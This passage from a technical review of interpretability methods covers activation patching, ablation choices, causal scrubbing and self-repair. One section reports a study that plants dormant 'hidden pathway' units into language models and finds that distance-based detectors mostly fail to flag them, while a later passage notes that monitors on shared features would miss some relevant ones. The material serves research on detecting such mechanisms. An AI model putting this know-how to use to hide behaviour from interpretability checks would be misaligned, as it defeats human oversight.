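Resample ablation and counterfactual patching insert activations from real inputs. But many experiments copy only part of an activation, such as one neuron or one direction, and that part can combine with the rest of the existing activation to form a state that no real input produces.

Grant and Han use a two-dimensional example to show how an intervention can push a model into a state it never reaches. Suppose the natural activations for some class of inputs fill a disc of radius $r$ centred on $(0, 0)$. One input gives the activation $(r, 0)$ and another gives $(0, r)$, both on the edge of the disc. If a researcher replaces the second coordinate of $(r, 0)$ with the second coordinate of $(0, r)$, the result is $(r, r)$. Its distance from the centre is $\sqrt{r^2 + r^2} \approx 1.41r$, well outside the disc.

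Grant and Han prove that boxes with sides parallel to the axes are the only convex shapes in which no swap lands outside the shape. In such a box, each coordinate can take any of its values regardless of the others' values, which is unlikely in a network whose neurons respond to overlapping features of the same text.

### How far common methods stray

Grant and Han measured this in language models for three methods. Mean-difference patching adds a steering vector to an activation. Sparse autoencoder reconstruction replaces an activation with the autoencoder's approximation of it. Distributed alignment search (DAS) uses gradient descent to choose which part of an activation to swap.

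A researcher using DAS starts with a hypothesis about the computation, written as a small program with named variables. For the IOI task, one variable might record whether the repeated name came first or second in the sentence. DAS then looks for directions in the activation that hold this variable. For a single direction $v$ of length 1, the swap is

$$\hat{h} = h_{\text{target}} + (v \cdot h_{\text{source}} - v \cdot h_{\text{target}})\, v.$$

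The patched activation $\hat{h}$ matches the source input along $v$ and the target input in every other direction. Training adjusts $v$, but not the model's weights, until the swap changes the output as the program predicts. The usual score, interchange intervention accuracy, is the share of swaps on new pairs of inputs after which the model gives the predicted answer.

Grant and Han compared natural and patched activations using the earth mover's distance, which is the average distance the points in one set would have to move to form the other. They tested mean-difference patching and autoencoder reconstructions in Llama 3 8B Instruct, and DAS in a 7-billion-parameter model of the same family. With all three methods, the patched activations were further from the natural ones than natural activations were from each other. The autoencoder result is perhaps the most surprising, because a perfect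 autoencoder would have left the activations unchanged.

Grant and Han stress that these distances don't make the methods' conclusions wrong. DAS reached high accuracy despite them. An unnatural state is a problem only if the later layers respond to it differently than they would to a natural one.

### Harmless and pernicious divergence

Grant and Han use "divergence" to mean the difference between a patched activation and natural ones. They consider it *harmless* if it doesn't affect the later computation. For example, adding a change $v$ to an activation $h$ doesn't affect the output of a weight matrix $W$ if $Wv = 0$, because then $W(h + v) = Wh$. Divergence can also be harmless when a later layer depends only on the sign of a number. A patch may then combine values that never occur together naturally, but the output stays the same as long as the sign does.

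Whether a divergence is harmless depends on what the researcher is claiming. A change $v$ with $Wv = 0$ does not affect the output of the matrix $W$, but it changes what the individual weights contribute to that output, so it could mislead a researcher who wants to explain those contributions.

Divergence is *pernicious* if it activates a hidden pathway, which is a computation that an intervention can trigger but ordinary inputs never do. Grant and Han construct a small network with three hidden units as an example. It assigns an input to class A if the units' sum is above zero, and to class B otherwise. The researcher adds the average difference between the classes to each class B state, expecting the network to treat the result as class A.

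| State | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First natural A | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Second natural A | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| First natural B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Second natural B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| First B, patched | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Second B, patched | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

The patch works both times, so its success rate is 100%. But the first patched state becomes class A only because of unit 3, which is zero for every natural input. A researcher who looked only at the output would conclude that the patch had reproduced the normal difference between the classes.

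A patch can also have a side effect that appears only in some contexts. Grant and Han add a third class, C, and a number supplied by the rest of the input. With the first patched state, the network answers A when this number is below 0.75 and C when it is above. Unpatched states never give C when the number is below 1. The C answers between 0.75 and 1 are therefore a side effect of the patch, and a researcher who tested only lower values would miss them. Grant and Han recommend testing interventions in varied contexts, though it is impossible to test every context.

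They also tried to train the divergence away. For each swap, their method finds natural activations that already have the variable values the patched one should have, and averages them. It then adds a penalty to the training of DAS:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CL}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\|\hat{h} - h_{\text{CL}}\|^2 - \tfrac{1}{2}\cos(\hat{h}, h_{\text{CL}}),$$

where $h_{\text{CL}}$ is the average and CL stands for "counterfactual latent". The first term penalises distance from the average and the second rewards pointing in the same direction. In the 7-billion-parameter model, a small weight on this penalty reduced the divergence without lowering accuracy. In an artificial task with ten classes, a version of the penalty that covered only the directions relevant to the task, and replaced the usual training goal, cut the earth mover's distance from 0.032 to 0.007. Accuracy was above 99% both ways.

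The artificial task also gives some evidence about new conditions. Grant and Han learned the directions on one group of classes and tested them on another, using a separate network for each group. Directions learned with the penalty transferred better. Across 30 training runs, divergence during training accounted for 73% of the variation in accuracy on the new classes, and accuracy tended to be lower when divergence was higher. The result comes from one small network design with two relevant dimensions, so it shows only that divergence *can* predict poor transfer. The penalty also reduces every kind of divergence, and Grant and Han warn that a smaller divergence may still activate a hidden pathway.

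### The dispute over dormant directions

Researchers were arguing about hidden pathways before Grant and Han's work. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed that DAS can find a direction that the model doesn't use. Their simplest example is a network that copies a number $x$ to its output through three hidden units:

$$x \;\to\; (x,\, 0,\, x) \;\to\; 0 \cdot x + 2 \cdot 0 + 1 \cdot x = x.$$

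Unit 3 copies $x$ to the output. Unit 1 also holds $x$, but it is disconnected because its output weight is 0. Unit 2 is dormant, meaning that it could affect the output but is 0 for every input.

Patching from an input of 5 into an input of 1, along the direction halfway between units 1 and 2, changes the hidden state from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. Patching unit 3 would have produced the same output. The patch uses the difference between the two inputs in the disconnected unit to change the dormant unit, which affects the output. Patching either of these units alone would have left the output at 1.

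Makelov and colleagues found something similar in GPT-2 small. On the IOI task, they used DAS to look for the position signal that passes from the S-Inhibition heads to the Name Movers. They searched the eighth layer's MLP, which lies between the two sets of heads but contributes little to the task. An MLP layer in this model has 3,072 neurons and 768 outputs, so at least three quarters of the dimensions are disconnected from the layer's output.

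Patching the direction that DAS found lowered the logit difference by 46.7% on average, but patching the entire MLP activation, which includes that direction, raised it by 8%. When Makelov and colleagues removed the disconnected part of the direction, the drop shrank to 13.5%, as they would expect if most of the effect came from combining that part with a dormant one.

The effect of patching a direction in the residual stream depended much less on the disconnected part. Patching the full direction lowered the logit difference by 140.7%, enough to reverse the model's preference on average, and patching it without the disconnected part still lowered the difference by 127.5%. Makelov and colleagues concluded that patching can find real variables, and that the residual stream is less prone to the problem than MLP layers are. They also argued that misleading directions probably exist in most MLP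 layers between two communicating components.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), several of whom had developed DAS, rejected the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They argued that activations naturally vary along disconnected directions, so a faithful description of a variable may well include some of that variation. They also applied the test of removing the disconnected part to unit 3 of the toy network, the unit that Makelov and colleagues regard as the correct answer. By their calculation, only 20% of the effect remained and the output was 1.8 instead of 5, so the test would wrongly reject unit 3.

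That calculation depends on a choice of scale. Makelov and colleagues patch along directions of length 1. If the remaining part of unit 3 is rescaled to length 1, the patched state is (1, 1.6, 1.8) and the output is 5 again, so the whole effect survives. According to a footnote in the reply, rescaling makes the problem worse, but here it removes the problem. This doesn't show that the test works, because the misleading direction also passes. A toy network with a single output is too small to settle the question.

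The argument about GPT-2 is stronger. The MLP direction changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases, far below the model's accuracy on the task. Wu and colleagues interpret this as a failure to find anything. They point out that the average logit difference can drop by half without changing any answer, for example if the probability of the right name falls from 0.505 to 0.5025. Makelov and colleagues had defended the measure by arguing that several components often perform the same function, so three components with an effect of this size could together change the answer.

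Wu and colleagues criticise a second experiment, on recalling facts, because it trained each direction on a single pair of facts. Such a direction may only produce the one answer it was trained on. They recommend training on many examples and testing on others.

The two groups broadly agree on the measurements. When Wu and colleagues repeated the IOI experiment, they reached about 70% accuracy in the residual stream and 4% in the MLP. A researcher who required high accuracy would therefore have correctly chosen the residual stream. It was still unclear whether a hidden pathway could also produce high accuracy on new examples.

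### Planting pathways to test the detectors

In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) built hidden pathways into GPT-2 small, Pythia-1.4B, Pythia-6.9B and Qwen2.5-7B, pretrained language models with 124 million to 7 billion parameters. In one task, the model chose "is" or "are" after phrases such as "The keys near the cabinet". In the other, it chose "he" or "she" after phrases such as "The king from Paris said that". The study covers 928 configurations and 1,405,500 interventions.

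Each planted unit responds to one direction in the input of a later MLP layer. It outputs zero until the value along that direction passes a threshold, which Liu and Chen set slightly above the highest value that any benchmark prompt produced. The 24 units added to each model therefore output zero on every benchmark prompt and leave the model's answers unchanged. An intervention that pushes the value past the threshold activates the unit, which then changes the logit difference.

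Liu and Chen built the pathways in four ways. One design uses new units, another pushes a single existing neuron outside its normal range, and a third does the same to 64 existing neurons. Inspecting each neuron separately reveals the pathway in these three designs. The fourth spreads the effect over 128 neurons and keeps each within its normal range, so only the combination is unusual.

Liu and Chen could switch the pathways off, so they knew which interventions depended on them. They counted an intervention as a wrong-mechanism success if it produced the intended answer but the answer flipped back with the pathways off. They then asked how well various warning signs separate these from genuine successes.

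They scored each warning sign by AUROC, which is the probability that the sign rates a randomly chosen wrong-mechanism success as more suspicious than a randomly chosen genuine one. A perfect warning sign scores 1 and guessing scores 0.5. A score below 0.5 means the sign tends to rate genuine successes as more suspicious.

| Detector | Pathways visible in single neurons | Pathways within normal ranges |
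|---|---|---|
| Distance to nearest natural activation | 0.21–0.62 | 0.20–0.54 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.28–0.82 | 0.30–0.68 |
| Clamping later neurons | 0.82–1.00 | 0.39–0.94 |
| Projecting onto nearby natural activations, then clamping | 0.82–0.99 | 0.48–0.90 |

The ranges cover both tasks and all four models. The detectors in the first two rows, which look only at the patched site, did poorly. On the gender task, the distance to the nearest natural activation scored between 0.21 and 0.46, so wrong-mechanism successes usually lay *closer* to natural activations than genuine ones did. Liu and Chen suggest that a pathway lets a small, ordinary-looking shift change the decision, while a genuine success often needs a larger shift. Exceeding a planted pathway's threshold by one standard deviation typically moved the logit difference by about 3, and weaker pathways might not show the same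 reversal.

Distance worked better when Liu and Chen included failed interventions and used it to predict which ones the pathways dominated, with nearest-neighbour scores from 0.53 to 0.84. Distance can therefore help find patches that disturb the model, but it is a poor guide to which successful patches to trust, and researchers draw their conclusions from the successful ones.

The *reward-lens* library (Nadaf, 2026) already uses distance to flag patches. It is built for studying reward models, which score a language model's replies during training. Its measure is Mahalanobis distance, which is how far an activation lies from the average, relative to how much activations normally vary in each direction. The library labels a flagged patch pernicious if the patch has a large effect, and harmless otherwise. Liu and Chen did not test this library, but their results suggest it could miss a patch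 that succeeds through the wrong mechanism while staying close to the natural activations, and could label a genuine success pernicious because it needed a large change.

Liu and Chen's own detector first records the activation range of each MLP neuron in the layers after the patch, over natural prompts with the same answer. It then repeats the patched run while holding each of these neurons inside its range, and measures how much the logit difference falls. The score is this fall divided by the logit difference on a typical natural prompt. If the difference falls from 4 to 1 and the typical difference is 3, the score is (4 − 1)/3 = 1. Harmless changes that have no effect on the later layers score 0.

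For pathways visible in single neurons, this method scored at least 0.82 in every model and task. The method's design partly guarantees this result, because clamping a new unit to its natural value of zero nearly switches the pathway off. Liu and Chen treat these cases as a sanity check.

Clamping scored between 0.39 and 0.70 on the three larger models in the harder test, where every neuron stays within its range. The version that first moves the later activations towards nearby natural ones scored 0.73 to 0.85 on the Pythia models and on Qwen's verb task, but only 0.48 on Qwen's gender task, where none of the detectors was reliably better than guessing. Individual scores are also unstable. When Liu and Chen repeated one GPT-2 configuration on a different graphics card, the number of wrong-mechanism successes fell from 246 to 66 and one score changed by 0.21.

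### High accuracy through the wrong mechanism

DAS often found the planted pathways. On GPT-2's gender task, with pathways visible in single neurons, it produced the intended answer on 87% to 91% of new pairs. In 90% to 95% of those successes, the pathways supplied more than half of the final logit difference. Across all four models, that share of successes ranged from 81% to 100%.

These results make high accuracy less reassuring than Wu and colleagues take it to be. Liu and Chen trained DAS on many examples and tested it on others, and it still succeeded mostly by the wrong route. The test pairs came from the same templates as the training pairs, so the test would not have exposed this.

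How often DAS relies on the visible pathways seems to depend on the model's own mechanism. On the verb task, GPT-2 has a strong natural signal, and DAS relied on these pathways in at most 7% of its successes. The share was higher in larger models and reached 47% to 76% in Qwen.

Liu and Chen also ran a restricted version of DAS that could not use the directions most likely to carry the real signal: the 32 directions along which natural activations vary most, and the direction DAS had found in the unmodified model. On the gender task, restricted DAS still succeeded in about 8% to 26% of cases when the planted pathways were visible in single neurons. Most of those successes, and all of them in GPT-2, depended on the planted pathways.

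In GPT-2, penalising unnatural activity in the later layers helped ordinary DAS. On the gender task, the share of successes that relied on visible pathways fell from at least 98.5% to below 5%, while the success rate fell only from 94–98% to 87–89%. The penalty did not help restricted DAS, where 92% to 100% of the remaining successes still relied on those pathways. The penalty can redirect the search towards the real mechanism only if the search can reach it.

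### How common the problem is without planting

Planted pathways show what could go wrong but not how often it does, so Liu and Chen ran their clamping test on unmodified models. They counted a success as suspect if clamping removed more than one typical natural logit difference. For ordinary patching, mean-difference patching and DAS, at most 0.8% of successes in GPT-2 and the Pythia models were suspect, and none in Qwen.

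Restricted DAS gave mixed results. When Liu and Chen excluded only one main direction of variation and the direction that ordinary DAS had found, it succeeded in 24% to 33% of cases in Pythia-6.9B. None of the 2,232 successes was suspect. The natural explanation is that the real signal occupies more directions than they excluded, which fits Wu and colleagues' view that variables are widely distributed.

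In Qwen2.5-7B, about 30% of restricted DAS's successes on the verb task were suspect (49 of 154 with one main direction excluded and 47 of 155 with four). On the gender task, the figures were 10 of 71 and 8 of 69. All of these came from patches at the final token in the same layer. The neurons involved are active on ordinary prompts, but the patch pushed them outside their normal range.

Liu and Chen call these cases only candidates, because an unmodified model has no switch that would confirm them. Clamping can also exaggerate a dependence if later layers react to the clamp. Still, most researchers don't exclude the best directions before searching, and the methods they do use showed almost no sign of the problem.

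The near-zero rates are good evidence that standard methods rarely push single neurons into decisive, abnormal activity on these tasks, but they provide almost no evidence about abnormal combinations of normal values. In the models with planted pathways, the same criterion caught 80% to 94% of wrong-mechanism successes when single neurons left their normal range, but at most 2.6% when only the combination was unusual. The test also examines only MLP neurons at the last position, so it would miss a pathway that ran through attention heads or earlier positions.

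### Whether unusual inputs reach the same states

A researcher who wants to know how a model handles the prompts in a study should discount any result that depends on a hidden pathway, one that is inactive on those prompts. The same result might be useful for a safety question, because unusual inputs, like interventions, can put the network into unusual states, and the pathway may be active on other text.

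"Natural" in these studies means natural for a particular set of prompts. Liu and Chen's gender prompts combine 20 pairs of nouns with 20 places and 12 verbs. Their planted units activate between 0.05 and 0.8 standard deviations above the highest value these prompts produce, so a legal contract or a jailbreak might well activate them without any intervention. Fine-tuning could also activate a unit by lowering its threshold or raising its input values. The patch that first activated the unit would then have been informative about deployment, even though it was misleading about the model's behavior on the benchmark.

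*Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (2026) reports one of the few direct tests of whether a prompt can reproduce the internal state that steering creates. It used an algorithm that tries to recover a prompt from activations, and also tried prompts with many worked examples. Neither approach produced the steered activations, which supports the view that steering creates states no text can reach. The experiments don't prove this, because nobody can search every prompt.

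A patched state can also matter for safety even if no prompt reproduces it exactly. A hidden pathway becomes active across a whole region of states, as the planted units do for any value above their threshold, so an unusual prompt could enter that region and trigger the same behaviour.

*Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins* (Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues, 2026) compared activations from random web documents with artificial ones generated to have the same mean and covariance. A Mahalanobis check uses only those two properties, so it is unlikely to tell the two groups apart. But the models processed them differently. Natural activations generally grew in size from layer to layer, while artificial ones shrank at many layers. At the layer where this difference was clearest, it separated the two groups with an AUROC of 0.965 to 0.997, depending on the model.

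As the artificial activations passed through more layers, their growth came to resemble that of natural ones. Finlayson and colleagues interpret this as error correction, in which later layers move a disturbed state back towards a region occupied by activations from natural text. If that is right, many off-distribution patches may return to such a region within a few layers, which could help explain why Liu and Chen found so few suspect successes in unmodified models. Some interventions would also be more relevant to deployment than they appear from the patched activation alone, because an unusual input and an unusual patch might lead to the same region.

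In Llama 3 8B Instruct, Finlayson and colleagues found one region for replies that refuse a request and another for replies that comply. Steering at a single token could move a harmless request into the refusal region and make the model refuse. The model also reaches that region without steering, even if the exact state was new. However, random web text contains few deliberate attacks, so the study doesn't show whether attacks lead to these regions or to others.

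Error correction evidently doesn't repair all the effects of steering. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) used questions such as "What is four days after Monday?" to compare steering in a straight line with steering along the curve on which natural activations lie. Straight-line steering produced outputs unlike the model's natural ones, while following the curve gave outputs much closer to those of an unmodified run. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) found a similar difference when trying to make a model predict numbers from a chosen distribution.

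Liu and Chen's suspect cases in Qwen would be a good place to check whether real inputs can produce the same states as patches, because the clamping test already shows which neurons left their normal range and by how much. A researcher could run the unmodified model on ordinary documents, known jailbreaks and other unusual text, and see whether the same neurons reach the same values and push the answer in the same direction. If they did, the patches would have shown behaviour that real inputs can trigger. If no input came close, the patches would more likely be artefacts of the search.

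## The same circuit under different replacement values

If a conclusion about a circuit changes when a researcher inserts a random activation instead of an average one, it is unlikely to hold under the uncontrolled changes that models meet in deployment. Several studies have checked for this sensitivity by varying only the ablation and keeping the model, task and circuit fixed. Different results from two ablations are a clear warning that the conclusion may not hold. Two ablations can also agree because they have the same flaw, so agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

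### The IOI circuit's score

Wang and colleagues measured a faithfulness score of 87% for the IOI circuit by replacing the outputs of heads outside the circuit with averages over about seven sentences per template, and keeping each circuit head intact only at the token positions where the circuit uses it. Miller and colleagues changed these choices and the way of averaging the results.

| Change to the procedure | Effect on the score |
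|---|---|
| Resample instead of mean ablation | Lower, though not significantly so when ablating connections |
| Ablating connections instead of whole heads | Substantially higher |
| Ignoring token positions | Lower |
| More sentences in the average | Higher |
| Averaging each prompt's percentage | Substantially higher |

The second row matters most for the original claim. Wang and colleagues described a set of connections between heads but tested it by ablating whole heads. This leaves every connection between two circuit heads in place, including those missing from their diagram. Ablating connections at the specified positions is closer to what they proposed, and it gave a median score well above 100%. That counts against the circuit, which is supposed to reproduce the model's behaviour, not exceed it.

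The difference in the last row comes only from how the scores are averaged. Suppose the full model has logit differences of 4 and 1 on two prompts, and the circuit has 3 and 2. Dividing the circuit's average by the model's gives 2.5/2.5, or 100%. Averaging the two prompts' percentages, 75% and 200%, gives 137.5% from the same runs. In the real data, scores on single prompts varied enormously, and a few were in the tens of thousands of percent. The circuit matched the model on average but not on many individual sentences.

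The choice of replacement values changed how complete the circuit looked, and therefore whether a researcher would have kept searching for missing parts. This doesn't imply that the 26 heads are irrelevant to the task. Miller and colleagues found similar sensitivity to replacement values in two other published circuits.

Miller and colleagues also showed that the right circuit can depend on the ablation even when the whole algorithm is known. One of their compiled Tracr models reports, at each position, what proportion of the characters so far are "x". One of its connections carries only the position of each token, which is the same for every input. Resample ablation leaves that information intact, so the connection looks unnecessary, whereas zero ablation destroys it and makes the connection look essential. Earlier researchers had tested three search algorithms that use or approximate resample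 ablation, but they treated the zero-ablation circuit as the correct answer, and all three algorithms seemed to make mistakes. When Miller and colleagues used the resample-ablation circuit as the correct answer instead, all three recovered it perfectly.

Each circuit is correct for a different question, and either question may matter in deployment. For example, someone who wants to know what could go wrong on unusually long inputs would need the connection that resample ablation leaves out.

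Researchers can also corrupt the input by adding Gaussian noise to the embeddings of certain tokens. Fred Zhang and Neel Nanda (2023) compared this with swapping in other real tokens. They warned that noise can push the model far from its usual activations, and recommended swapping tokens instead.

### Necessity and specificity

*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) tested five newer models, with 2 to 4 billion parameters, on six tasks, including the IOI task, two-digit addition and school science questions. For each of 1,000 examples per task, two automated methods, EAP-IG and RelP, estimated how much each part of the model mattered. Both use gradients to approximate the effect of counterfactual patching without running a separate patch for every part. A task's circuit contained the parts that ranked in the top 10% on at least half of the examples.

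They then asked whether each circuit was necessary for its task. Ablating any large set of parts does some harm, so they compared the circuit with a random set containing the same number and types of parts:

$$\text{necessity} = \frac{\text{accuracy without the random set} - \text{accuracy without the circuit}}{\text{accuracy of the intact model}}.$$

If these accuracies are 90%, 40% and 100%, necessity is 0.5. Specificity is the gap between the damage from ablating a task's own circuit and the average damage from ablating the other five tasks' circuits. A gap of zero means that ablating the other circuits does as much damage, on average, as ablating the task's own.

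They ran everything with zero ablation and repeated it with mean ablation.

| Circuit | Necessity, zero | Necessity, mean | Specificity gap, zero | Specificity gap, mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLP layers, EAP-IG | 0.56 | 0.59 | 0.7 points | 1.6 points |
| Heads and MLP layers, RelP | 0.11 | 0.14 | 5.4 points | 6.9 points |
| Single neurons, EAP-IG | 0.49 | 0.49 | 29.4 points | 36.1 points |
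| Single neurons, RelP | 0.50 | 0.45 | 26.8 points | 30.7 points |

The main conclusions held under different replacement values. Circuits made of heads and MLP layers were often necessary but barely specific, while circuits made of neurons were much more specific. Some figures changed, such as the necessity of RelP's neuron circuits, which fell from 0.48 to 0.39 in one Llama model and from 0.49 to 0.36 in the other.

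The search method mattered far more than the replacement value. For the same task, the EAP-IG and RelP circuits shared on average only 23% of the attention heads and MLP layers that appeared in either one, while EAP-IG's circuits for two different tasks shared 56%. A researcher who checked only that zero and mean ablation agreed would not have noticed how much the circuit depended on the search method.

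Because the circuits have low specificity, ablating the heads and MLP layers behind a dangerous ability would probably remove unrelated abilities too. In Llama-3.2-3B, 14 of the 17 components common to all six circuits were whole MLP layers, which plausibly do general processing that every task needs.

Neuron circuits have a different weakness in that few neurons recur from one example to the next. With EAP-IG, the task's shared circuit typically covered 3.9% of the neurons that mattered on a given example, compared with 88.6% for heads and MLP layers. Sparse autoencoder features in Gemma 2 2B behaved much like neurons. Ablating the 256 features that recurred across IOI sentences left accuracy at 100%, but ablating each sentence's own most important features made the correct name far less likely. Li and Subramani conclude that the shared features represent the sentence template and that the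 features that select the name vary by sentence. A monitor attached to the shared features would therefore miss the ones that select the name.

### Damage that depends on size and place

Two ablations can also agree because both disturb the model at the same fragile spot. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* tested this in an image classifier that combines attention blocks with Mamba blocks, another kind of layer that passes information between positions. Mean ablation changes each channel of a block's output by some amount. The researchers shuffled these amounts across channels, so the disturbance had the same size and location but no longer matched what the block had computed.

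On 50,000 images, the shuffled change lowered accuracy almost as much as the real ablation. Ablating single blocks of the smallest model lowered accuracy by 0.08 to 1.13 percentage points. Averaged over the 12 blocks, the real and shuffled losses differed by 0.016 points, and the real ablation was significantly worse for only one block. The block with the largest loss under real ablation, 1.13 points, lost 1.29 points under shuffling. An ordinary ablation study would have ranked this block first because of its position in the model rather than what it computes.

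This near-match is partly because removing each block does little damage. In relative terms, the damage was about as specific to the blocks' content as in Swin-T, an image model that uses only attention. But the test can detect the effect of content, since real and shuffled damage differed significantly in seven of 12 layers in DeiT-Small, another attention-only model.

Resample ablation would not have exposed the problem, because it ranked the 12 blocks almost exactly as mean ablation did, with a correlation of 0.96. It also did more damage, as expected. The difference between two random activations is typically about $\sqrt{2}$ times as large as the difference between one activation and the average, so resampling disturbs the same fragile places more.

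This makes Li and Subramani's rerun less reassuring. Their random sets had the same number and type of parts as the circuits but were not matched for the size of the disturbance, so some of the measured necessity could come from the circuits being in fragile locations. Fragility is less able to explain the large specificity gaps for neurons, because the same neurons would have to be fragile on one task and robust on the others.

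Ablating all six of the vision model's attention blocks together lowered its score by 20.58 points, almost seven times the sum of the losses from ablating each block alone. Shuffled changes to the same blocks lowered the score by at most 7.81 points, even when the researchers shuffled neighbouring blocks in the same way so that their disturbances still added up. The blocks' content evidently matters, but the other blocks compensate when any single one is ablated.

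The study also includes a rare direct test of whether an ablation result survives a distribution shift. The researchers repeated the comparison on 10,000 images with four kinds of corruption. The damage from real and shuffled ablations now differed in four of the 12 blocks under JPEG compression, four under random noise, five under blur and none under reduced contrast. Under noise, some early Mamba blocks lost up to 4.1 points more from the real ablation than from the shuffled one. So the finding that single blocks carry little content that matters held under only one of the four corruptions, reduced contrast.

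Those tests still used averages from clean images, and a mismatched average can itself distort the result. On larger images, the researchers found a content effect of 0.23 points with recalculated averages and none with the old ones. Anyone who repeats a mean ablation on new data has to decide whether to recalculate the average on that data.

### Causal scrubbing

A faithfulness test doesn't change the circuit's own activations, so it can't show whether the researcher has understood what those activations represent. Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* addresses this by turning an explanation into a list of activation swaps that shouldn't affect the model's behavior if the explanation is correct.

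Suppose a researcher believes that an S-Inhibition head in the IOI circuit sends the Name Movers only the position where the repeated name first appeared, and that a certain MLP layer plays no part. To test this on one sentence, the researcher copies the head's activation from a random second sentence where the repeated name first appeared in the same position, and the MLP layer's activation from any sentence. The researcher makes all such swaps at once, repeats this over many sentences, and measures how much of the model's performance remains. Performance would probably fall, because the head also transmits the identity of the repeated name, which the swap scrambles. The explanation would then fail the test even though the researcher had identified the right head.

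The strictest version makes a separate swap for every path through the network. Miller and colleagues note that this is often impractical because the number of paths grows exponentially with the number of layers.

Even unusually clean circuits fail this test. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small models on Python code while forcing most of the weights to zero, leaving as few as about one in a thousand nonzero. One resulting circuit, which closes a string with the right kind of quotation mark, has 12 nodes and 9 connections. Such circuits still perform their tasks when every other node is fixed at its average over the training data, and ablating them severely harms the full model's performance.

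Causal scrubbing adds two requirements: activations that supposedly mean the same thing must be interchangeable, and the circuit must still work when irrelevant nodes take any value they have in training, not only their average. Gao and colleagues met the first requirement only on some tasks, and in early tests the second was much harder to satisfy than mean ablation. Their conclusion that a few nodes suffice for each task therefore holds when the rest of the network is fixed at its average values, but not when it varies as it would in use.

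They argue that this loss of rigour "is not so bad" because an abnormal average can matter only if the circuit depends on supposedly irrelevant nodes, and it should then hurt performance much more often than it helps. This is reasonable for a circuit chosen in advance, but their algorithm searches for the smallest set of nodes that works *while* the others are set to their averages, so it may find the rare sets that those averages happen to help. The natural check is to test the finished circuit with resampled values, and the difficulty they had with this suggests that the algorithm does find such sets.

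Their case against counterfactual patching is stronger. In a task where the model must track whether a variable holds a set or a string, patching misses the nodes that copy the variable's name, because both prompts in a pair use the same name. Mean ablation finds those nodes.

Causal scrubbing still takes its swaps from a chosen dataset. In the standard IOI sentences, the repeated name is always the person who gives something, so an explanation based on "the repeated name" permits the same swaps as one based on "the giver", and scrubbing can't distinguish them. The two explanations would permit different swaps if the dataset included sentences that repeated the recipient's name as well.

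### Optimal ablation

An inserted value can do harm in two ways. It deletes what the component knew about the input, and it may also supply false information that misleads later layers. Li and Janson, in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, call the second effect spoofing. They try to minimise it by replacing the component's activation with whichever constant does the least damage:

$$a^* = \arg\min_a \; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\big[\,L(M(x; a),\, M(x))\,\big].$$

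Here $M(x)$ is the model's normal output on input $x$, $M(x; a)$ is its output with the component fixed at $a$, $L$ measures the difference between the two outputs, and $D$ is the set of task inputs. In practice, the researcher starts from the average activation and adjusts it by gradient descent.

For example, suppose two components are both +1 on half of the inputs and both −1 on the other half, and the output is their sum, so it is +2 or −2. Resampling the first component gives it the right value half of the time. The rest of the time, the two components cancel and the output is 0, which is a squared error of 4, so the average squared error is 2. Fixing the first component at 0 makes the output +1 or −1, which is a squared error of 1 every time. Half of the error from resampling therefore comes from the false information that the resampled value adds.

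No replacement that ignores the input can do less damage than the best constant. Resampling, for instance, averages the damage from many constants, and that average can't be lower than the damage from the best one. Here the best constant is the mean, but in a network with nonlinear layers the two generally differ.

Li and Janson compared six ablations on the attention heads and MLP layers of GPT-2 small, using the IOI task. The table shows how closely each ablation's ranking of the components matched the ranking from counterfactual patching. It also shows, for the median component, the fraction of each ablation's damage that remained under optimal ablation.

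| Ablation | Rank correlation with counterfactual patching | Share of damage left under optimal ablation |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.590 | 11.1% |
| Resample | 0.828 | 17.7% |
| Mean | 0.825 | 33.0% |
| Mean over counterfactual prompts | 0.833 | 31.7% |
| Counterfactual patching | 1 | 88.9% |
| Optimal | 0.907 | 100% |

All the methods except zero ablation rank components in roughly the same order of importance, but they give very different estimates of how much each component matters. Li and Janson estimate that most of the damage resample ablation attributes to a typical component comes from passing misleading information to later layers.

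Wang and colleagues' handmade circuit also compared better with alternatives under optimal ablation. Under the older ablations, an automated search found smaller circuits with 84–85% less error than the handmade one. The best circuit of the same size had only 29% less error under optimal ablation.

Li and Janson also compared their method with Gaussian noise for finding where GPT-2 XL recalls facts, such as the location of the Eiffel Tower. They corrupted the name of the subject and then restored the normal activations of a few layers at a time. When the corruption was an optimised constant, restoring attention layers 30–34 at the last token recovered up to 42.6% of the lost probability. With noise, no group of five attention layers at that token recovered more than 20.2%. The method chooses the constant to make recovery as complete as possible, which favours high peaks, so its low values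 are better evidence. Groups centred on layers 15–23 recovered only 1.7% on average, compared with 7.0% with noise, so some of the small effects that noise had spread across the network were probably artefacts.

Optimal ablation depends heavily on its dataset, since the best constant for one mix of inputs may be bad for another. It also measures the *least* harm that losing a component's information can do, whereas new inputs don't tend to set the component to a harmless value. An attacker may even want a component to carry false information. Such spoofing makes it harder to measure what a component contributes, but it may be the effect to study when the concern is attacks.

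### Self-repair

When researchers ablate a component of a language model, later components often partly restore the output. This is called self-repair, or the Hydra effect. The backup heads in the IOI circuit are an example, and they can also be described as a negative interaction between components.

Self-repair can make the measured effect of ablating a head smaller than the head's direct contribution. Suppose a head normally adds 3 to the logit difference. When a researcher ablates it, later heads add 2.5 more than usual, so the total falls by only 0.5. The 0.5 accurately measures the effect of the ablation, but the head was contributing 3 in the normal run. A small ablation effect is therefore weak evidence that a component is unimportant.

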